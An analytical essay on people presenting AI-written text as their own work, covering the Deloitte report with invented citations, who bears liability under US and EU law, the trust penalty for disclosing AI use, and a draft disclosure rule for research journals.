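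On 22 August a journalist told the department that the report cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and contained other faulty references. Deloitte drafted a reply to the press saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". But its own list of corrections suggests that it had not merely got the titles of real sources wrong, because it substituted different works. In six footnotes it replaced one of the nonexistent books with a real chapter that Crawford had co-written. It also replaced a nonexistent article about social security with one about the office of Australia's information commissioner.

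Deloitte also assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist pointed out that the report attributed a quotation to a federal judge and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

A second set of correspondence, *Documents released under FOI* (2025), describes how Deloitte used AI. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September Deloitte told the finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause.

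Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because the payment was meant for a report that met professional standards, and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the contract's original value. Its chief executive apologised in October, admitting in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

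The invented sources gave the department enough reason to reject Deloitte's report, whether or not AI had written it. Deloitte also concealed its use of AI, which gave the department a second reason and delayed the explanation for the errors until after an outsider had found them. The department did not recover the full price. Deloitte stood by its findings, and the department said the substance of the review was unchanged.

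The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). But Deloitte's accompanying letter mentioned only the AI use that the department had approved for the technical work, not the use that had probably produced the false citations. A contract that requires "disclosure of AI use" should therefore require the contractor to state what each tool did. Otherwise, the contractor may disclose only the uses the client already knows about.

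### Why developers rarely pay

A claim against the model's developer could rest on negligence, defamation or product liability. The claimant has to show that a model produced the error, which company made it, that the company was at fault or the model was defective, and that this caused the loss. Hiding the use of AI can prevent the claimant from showing even the first of these, because the person harmed may never learn that a model was involved.

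By the time the person who claimed authorship admits that a model wrote the text, the conversation may be gone. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within about 30 days after the user deletes it. Without the original output, a developer can argue that the person introduced the error while editing.

A developer can also argue that the person who published the text unchecked caused the harm, and its terms of use support this argument. OpenAI's terms from December 2024 required users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and forbade them to present it as human-generated. They also limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or the user's payments over the past year, whichever was greater. A lawyer who filed a ChatGPT brief as their own work and then sued OpenAI would therefore be relying on a contract they had broken. The terms don't bind someone who only reads the published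 work, so a reader's claim would at least avoid that problem.

*Walters v. OpenAI* was a defamation suit in Georgia over ChatGPT's output. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl soon established that this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl knew, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that Walters had no damages to recover.

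The first and third grounds in *Walters* might not apply to AI-written work published under a person's name. People who read an accusation in a newspaper see a reporter's name and none of the chatbot's warnings, and publication can damage the accused person's reputation. The case against the reporter would be strong. OpenAI could still argue that it made the statement only to the reporter, and the claimant would still need to prove OpenAI's fault. *Walters* is one trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

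### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes some of these obstacles. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

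The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Models already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product. A substantial update counts as a new product, so later versions of the same model may come under the new rules. Member states must also write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August 2026 Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and five other countries had published bills, and Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania were further along, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025).

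Several of its provisions would help someone harmed by fronted work:

- A third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A developer could not escape by pointing out that the front should have checked, although fault by the injured person can count.
- Contract terms can't exclude the liability, and warnings alone don't make a defective product safe.
- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective.
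- The three-year limit for suing begins only when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Someone who didn't know a model was involved may therefore have longer to sue. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, whatever they knew.

The directive still excludes most of the losses that fronting has caused in known cases. Individuals can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The directive therefore doesn't cover a retracted paper, or purely financial losses such as a lawyer's fine or the cost of Deloitte's report.

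The directive also excludes information as such. A reader injured by a false drug dose in an e-book can't claim that the book is a defective product, but could argue that the model that wrote it was defective software. The directive doesn't clearly settle whether a false answer is a defect in the model or just information. Until a court decides, developers will probably argue that it is information.

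Anyone who puts their own name on a product becomes liable as its manufacturer, so a company that sells another firm's chatbot under its own brand is liable for the chatbot. This rule doesn't cover someone who puts their name on the chatbot's text, because the text isn't a product.

### A responsible name instead of a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label it. Publishers don't need the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that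 companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 3% of turnover.

The full guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) issued on 20 July, require somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and check its facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the final approval, the exception no longer applies. The responsible person or organisation must also be easy to find and contact, although their details can appear in a website's terms and conditions.

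The rule doesn't cover much of the AI-written work that people and firms present under their own names. The guidelines exclude AI-generated fantasy novels and a consultant's advice to a client. A published government report like Deloitte's would probably be covered, because it informs the public about how the state administers welfare. If so, it would have needed a label, since nobody had properly checked the citations.

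The EU AI Act's labelling exception allows a person to put their name to text that AI wrote, but only if someone has checked the text and someone takes responsibility for it. Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can publish an article that AI wrote in full without labelling it. Stanley Druckenmiller's column could have run in Europe exactly as it did in The Wall Street Journal, provided that editors had checked its claims. The publishing company can be the responsible party while a columnist's name stays on the article. Neither condition requires the byline to name the person who wrote the text, or even a real person, though laws against deceiving consumers may still forbid an invented author.

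For readers who mainly want accurate news, this is a reasonable trade because a fact-check protects them better than a label on an unchecked article. But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, was written by AI and properly checked, or breaks the rule. A regulator can find out only by asking the publisher for evidence of the review. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the exception more narrowly or broadly.

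### Cheap checks and crumple zones

The simplest view is that the signer should pay, because checking is cheap. Suppose a model writes a brief with 20 citations, each with a 5% chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A signer who looks up every citation and catches nine in ten of the false ones reduces this risk to about 10%. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes 100 minutes. Few other precautions reduce a risk so much for so little effort, and the signer is usually the last person who can check the citations before the document does harm.

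However, people may skip a check even when it is cheap. Suppose the check costs $500, at $300 an hour for the lawyer's time, and the penalty for a false citation is $3,000, the median fine in the American cases. If the court always notices, skipping the check costs an average of 0.64 × $3,000, or about $1,920. If the court notices less than about a quarter of the time, the lawyer saves money on average by not checking. Penalties alone may therefore be a weak incentive where nobody reads the footnotes, as in much of scholarly publishing.

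The anthropologist Madeleine Elish holds the other view. She argues that in automated systems the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the systems' design had given them confusing information and limited control.

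This idea poorly describes most lawyers who file invented cases. Heather Hersh in *Fletcher* was not handling a machine failure in an emergency. She could have opened the decisions she quoted, and she misled the court when it asked. The idea applies better to people with less control, such as the English prosecutor whose invented precedent reportedly came from an AI answer in an internet search, or a junior employee whose manager expects AI-assisted work by the end of the day.

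Elish's argument is also stronger for errors that many users encounter. Each signer can check one document with little effort, but a million signers checking 20 citations each would spend about 1.7 million hours. A developer may be able to do the work once and prevent many of these errors, as the makers of specialised academic search tools seem to have done with invented references. If only signers are liable, developers have less financial reason to do that.

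People who present a model's work as their own take the credit when it is good. They also expose themselves to the blame for its failures, because they have hidden evidence that could shift some of it to the developer. It seems fair to hold them fully liable for a false citation, because they could have found the error in minutes. Full liability is harder to justify when no ordinary check would have revealed the error, or when an employer left no time to check. A court dividing the blame should therefore ask how long it would have taken to find the error, and who decided that the signer wouldn't have that time.

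## Writing a disclosure rule that people follow

People who disclose that they used AI often lose some trust immediately, while most who don't disclose it face no consequences. Journals' AI policies have so far had no visible effect on how much authors use AI. A better rule has to start from why people don't disclose.

### What honesty costs

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some results from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertising disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell if the person said AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell further when somebody else exposed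 the AI use.

In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Participants who learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, against 2.81 from the others, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. Those who knew about ChatGPT also considered him less committed, less authentic and less typical in how he worked. The sample is small. The gap could also be narrower for other kinds of writing, because people may expect more personal attention in a dismissal letter.

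Disclosing AI use seems to harm even famous creators' reputations. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment in which participants heard the same short piece of video game music. The researchers told some of them that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Mentioning a collaboration with AI damaged both reputations, although participants assumed that Zimmer had relied on the AI less.

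In a second experiment, participants judged an advertising employee with a reputation for creativity. Depending on the version, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, claimed to use it only for administration, claimed to avoid it, or didn't mention it. Disclosing AI use hurt the employee's reputation, but claiming to avoid AI earned no more credit than silence. Carnevale gives no effect sizes for either experiment. The second result means that people who avoid AI have no reason to say so. If a rule makes disclosure optional, readers can't tell whether someone who says nothing avoided AI or is hiding its use.

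The largest set of experiments concerns creative writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 of them with 27,491 participants, according to the abstract reproduced by Lewis (2026) in *Selling Advice*. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports that participants rated writing 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI had produced it.

Software engineers may be an exception. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label changed competence ratings by 0.07 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but labelling the author as junior lowered them. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues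 also cite a study at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

This seems to conflict with Reimann's statement that even frequent AI users trusted people less after a disclosure. One explanation is that a workplace where everyone uses AI differs from scattered individuals who use it. Another is that the engineers could inspect the code, while someone judging a professor's grading has to take it on trust. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message describing the code. Outside software, anyone writing a rule should assume that people who disclose AI use will lose some trust.

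AI models increasingly help to review papers, so authors may also worry about how a disclosure will affect a model's rating. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to the 2027 ICLR conference, replaced their AI-use statements and had six AI reviewers rate them. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation where one of these three chose which papers to accept, disclosing the agent's role lowered the acceptance rate of papers that would otherwise have been accepted by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. An author whose agent ran the experiments therefore has a reason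 to write that AI "assisted" with them, as most of the real statements do.

### People who think they have nothing to disclose

Some people sincerely believe that a model's work is their own. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) use the title phrase for the mistake of treating AI-assisted output as evidence of one's independent ability. They suggest several causes. The user and the model exchange many small changes, so it is hard to say who contributed what. The text reads smoothly, which people take as a sign of skill. The user also does less of the thinking and can't see how the model produced its answer. For example, a person might list a programming language on a CV after building a working program that they could not repair without help.

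The paper's account is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it can't show how common the mistake is. It also cites research in which people didn't fully feel that AI-generated text was theirs but still declared themselves its author. Since they were aware of that doubt, a clear question might have prompted a different answer.

Memory is another problem. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a form for recording AI use, describes an experiment in which people came up with ideas and developed them alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they had the most trouble remembering the source of the mixed work. An author who fills in a disclosure form months after drafting a paper may leave things out without meaning to deceive anyone. The paper also reports that students who feel guiltier about using AI are less willing to admit it.

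People who have fooled themselves will answer yes to "Is this your own work?", so a rule can't fix these problems by asking that. Questions about actions, such as "Did a model write the first draft of any paragraph?", make it harder for authors to fool themselves, especially if they see the questions before they start.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose that admitting AI use costs an author 10 units of reputation, and that someone who hides it has a 2% chance of exposure. Hiding it then costs 2% of the penalty on average, so honesty pays only if the penalty is more than 10 / 0.02 = 500 units. In general:

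minimum penalty = cost of disclosing / chance of exposure

| Cost of disclosing | Penalty needed at a 2% chance of exposure | Penalty needed at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 500 | 100 |
| 2 units | 100 | 20 |
| 1 unit | 50 | 10 |

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure hurts more than a voluntary admission, but if the chance of exposure is 2%, it would have to hurt 50 times as much to make honesty worthwhile. A penalty like arXiv's one-year ban may be that severe for a young researcher, but arXiv imposes it only on authors who leave blatant evidence.

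Reducing the burden of disclosure from 10 units to 2 lowers the necessary penalty as much as raising the chance of exposure from 2% to 10%. Reducing the burden is usually better, because exposing five times as many people would require editors to investigate many more authors and put innocent ones under suspicion. The units are invented. Plenty of people disclose because they think it is right, but a rule shouldn't depend on their goodwill alone.

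An organisation can make disclosing AI use less risky for authors. It can ask everyone the same questions, so that answering them doesn't single anyone out. It can promise not to reject work just because the author used AI. It can also delay showing disclosures to the people who judge the work. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, suggest hiding disclosures of AI language help during peer review, because they may reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker.

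The amount of detail also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that a detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions, while a one-line disclosure left both about the same as no disclosure. But readers checked the article's sources most often after the detailed version. The extra checking helps accountability, since one purpose of disclosure is to get people to check, though a publisher may count it as a loss. A reasonable compromise is to print one line and link to the details.

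Disclosing AI use should still lower readers' trust in some cases, such as when a model wrote an entire article and nobody checked it.

### Six kinds of rule

| Rule | What it reveals | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | Nothing about how a particular work was made | Useful help, such as translation | Anyone who breaks it quietly |
| A general statement | That a model had some role | One sentence, and readers may assume the worst | What the model did and whether anyone checked |
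| A statement by task | Which parts deserve a closer look | A few minutes, and some distrust of heavy use | Uses that authors forget, understate or describe vaguely |
| A certificate of checking | Who answers for errors | The time it takes to check | How the work was made, and people who sign without checking |
| A retained provenance record | How the ideas and wording developed | Storage, privacy and somebody's time to read it | Private accounts and faked drafts |
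| A machine-readable tag | Which works involved AI, and sometimes which model | One line for each contribution | How much the model did, and anyone who omits the tag |

Any ban, like those at newspapers, gives people who used AI a reason to deny it. A ban may also lack support. The ICML conference asked 500 past reviewers to choose between a ban on AI in reviewing and a more permissive policy, and reported that the 74 who replied were fairly evenly divided. A ban makes most sense where the words have to come from a particular person, such as a witness.

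People who can't remember exactly what a model contributed to a document can still certify its facts, because anyone can check a citation regardless of where it came from. They would have trouble signing a certificate about AI use, like the one the Fifth Circuit dropped.

Provenance records provide the best evidence, but requiring them from everyone creates a lot of work, and requiring them only from people who admit using AI penalizes them for being honest. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* has the second problem. Reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. A senior reviewer can then compare the two versions, but a reviewer who denies using AI avoids the extra work. It is fairer to have everyone keep records and to request them only when there is a specific problem.

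### How the Linux kernel tags AI-assisted code

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, combine a tag with a human signature. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy at a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, and that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0. Levin promised to write the policy down but not to enforce it.

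Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, code written with AI help should carry a line in this form:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`

An AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify that the project may use the code. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it.

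Software can search for the "Assisted-by" line, so people can count AI-assisted changes or look for faults that one model keeps introducing. A sentence in a paper's acknowledgements is much less useful for either purpose. But the "Assisted-by" line looks the same whether the model suggested a variable name or wrote the whole change.

Kernel developers have since disagreed about how much the tag should include. Corbet, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the tool's name and version with "LLM", and at least one copy of the Linux kernel documentation contains the shorter form. Another patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, which developers discussed in July 2026, would delete the tag and keep the submitter's duties. The shorter tag still shows that a model helped, but it loses the detail needed to trace a recurring fault to a particular model. Deleting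 the tag would still leave a person responsible, but there would be no record of the AI's part.

Engineers may lose little by adding the tag. Butler and colleagues also put their disclosure in the message that accompanies a code change, and they detected no penalty. But their participants worked at one company, and volunteer maintainers who receive a lot of poor AI-written code might be less forgiving.

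### Why a high disclosure rate can tell readers little

Mohapatra and Pruthi studied two computer-science conferences with AI disclosure policies. They found disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. These rates are far higher than in most journals, but the disclosures do little to distinguish one paper from another. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data.

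Readers want nearly the opposite. In the same study, 109 computer-science researchers rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data had the highest average (4.02), while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Most (71%) also wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures. Authors may use AI for editing more than for anything else. They may also be most willing to disclose the uses that readers object to least.

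Some authors copied their disclosures. One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, which did not share authors. The AI detector Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement says that the model only improved the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. This could be true of all 95 papers, which make up less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures. But a reader can't tell whether the authors considered how they had used the model or pasted in convenient text.

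Vague policies encourage this. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined four major publishing societies, none of which says what details a disclosure should contain. They recommend making disclosure mandatory, recommended or optional depending on the task, and giving authors a template to fill in. A template will produce more identical wording, but that does no harm if authors have to say which of the listed tasks they used AI for, which they didn't, and how they checked the results.

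ICLR has adopted a similar approach for 2027. Every paper must have a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and authors receive a list of tasks and a sample statement. Leysen and colleagues read the sections in 160 of these submissions. In 61 of them, the authors reported at most help with writing and similar tasks. In another 98, they reported something more, such as help with code or the analysis, and 24 of those described an AI agent doing research largely on its own. No authors said they hadn't used AI.

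These disclosures seem more informative than the previous year's. The new rule may be the reason, but researchers' use of AI has also grown, and the two studies sorted the statements differently. Some authors were still vague, writing "data generation", for example, without saying what data the AI generated or why.

### Showing how someone judged the output

A precise statement of what a model did doesn't show whether anyone assessed the result. Mirończuk argues that authors should evaluate model output that shapes their judgement, in a way that suits the task. That might mean checking sources, running tests, comparing alternatives or explaining why they chose one suggestion over another.

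Mirończuk doesn't propose a new reporting requirement, and warns that disclosure rules can turn attention towards compliance. There is still a good case for asking authors to write one sentence about their evaluation. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about whether a test was suitable from "Claude suggested the statistical test", but can check a claim like "Claude suggested the test, and we got the same result with two alternatives". The evaluation sentence could be false, but it is harder to copy from another paper, and an author who can't write it will know that there is more work to do.

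### A draft rule for a research journal

1. All authors answer these questions, even if they used no AI. Did a model draft, rewrite or translate any passage? Did it write code, analyse data, or create data or images? Did it suggest a hypothesis, method or interpretation? Did it find or format references? Authors need not report corrections to spelling, grammar or punctuation.
2. For each yes, the authors name the tool and its version, if they know it. They say which parts it affected, who checked the output and how.
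3. Whether or not they used AI, the authors state who opened each cited source and confirmed that it supports the text.
4. Authors keep their drafts and AI conversations for two years after publication. An editor who finds a specific problem may request them, including from authors who reported no AI use.
5. The journal does not reject work merely because the authors used AI, though it may reject work that nobody checked. Reviewers see the answers only after they submit their reviews. Published papers carry a one-line summary that links to the full answers.
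6. Authors may correct an answer without penalty until an editor questions it. After that, a false answer or a nonexistent source can lead to rejection or retraction, once the authors have had a chance to explain. An AI detector's score is never sufficient evidence.

The exemption in the first item is deliberately narrow. Alex Glynn, whom Bradford interviewed about undisclosed AI use, criticises publishers for exempting "light editing" because the term has no clear boundary. Under this draft, authors must report any rewriting of a passage, however light.

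An honest light user might be a chemist who writes in her second language and has a model rephrase two paragraphs. She answers yes to one question and says she compared the new wording with her original. Reviewers don't see this disclosure when they judge her paper, and readers see one line. If this reduces the disadvantage of disclosing from 10 units to 1, a penalty of just over 50 units would make honesty worthwhile, even at a 2% chance of exposure. The third item takes her the most work. At five minutes each, 60 references take her and her co-authors five hours, although careful authors would already have done much of that work.

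A careless author who relies heavily on a model has it draft the introduction and supply the references, then skims the result. If he answers the disclosure questions truthfully, the editor knows to examine the introduction. If he copies the answers from his last paper, he still has to name somebody who opened each source. When a reference turns out not to exist, his statement that somebody opened it is false, and the editor can act without proving that a model wrote anything. This works reliably only if the journal runs a citation checker on every submission. The rule could still miss a real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

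A deliberate deceiver has a model invent the data and write the paper, looks up every reference, and answers no to all the questions about AI. Making disclosure less burdensome has no effect on him, because the truth would get his paper rejected. If avoiding rejection is worth 200 units to him and the chance of exposure is 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 units to deter him. He can also fake his drafts. The rule gives the editor a specific false statement to act on if a co-author comes forward, but to uncover the fraud itself, the journal has to ask for the raw data and have someone examine it.
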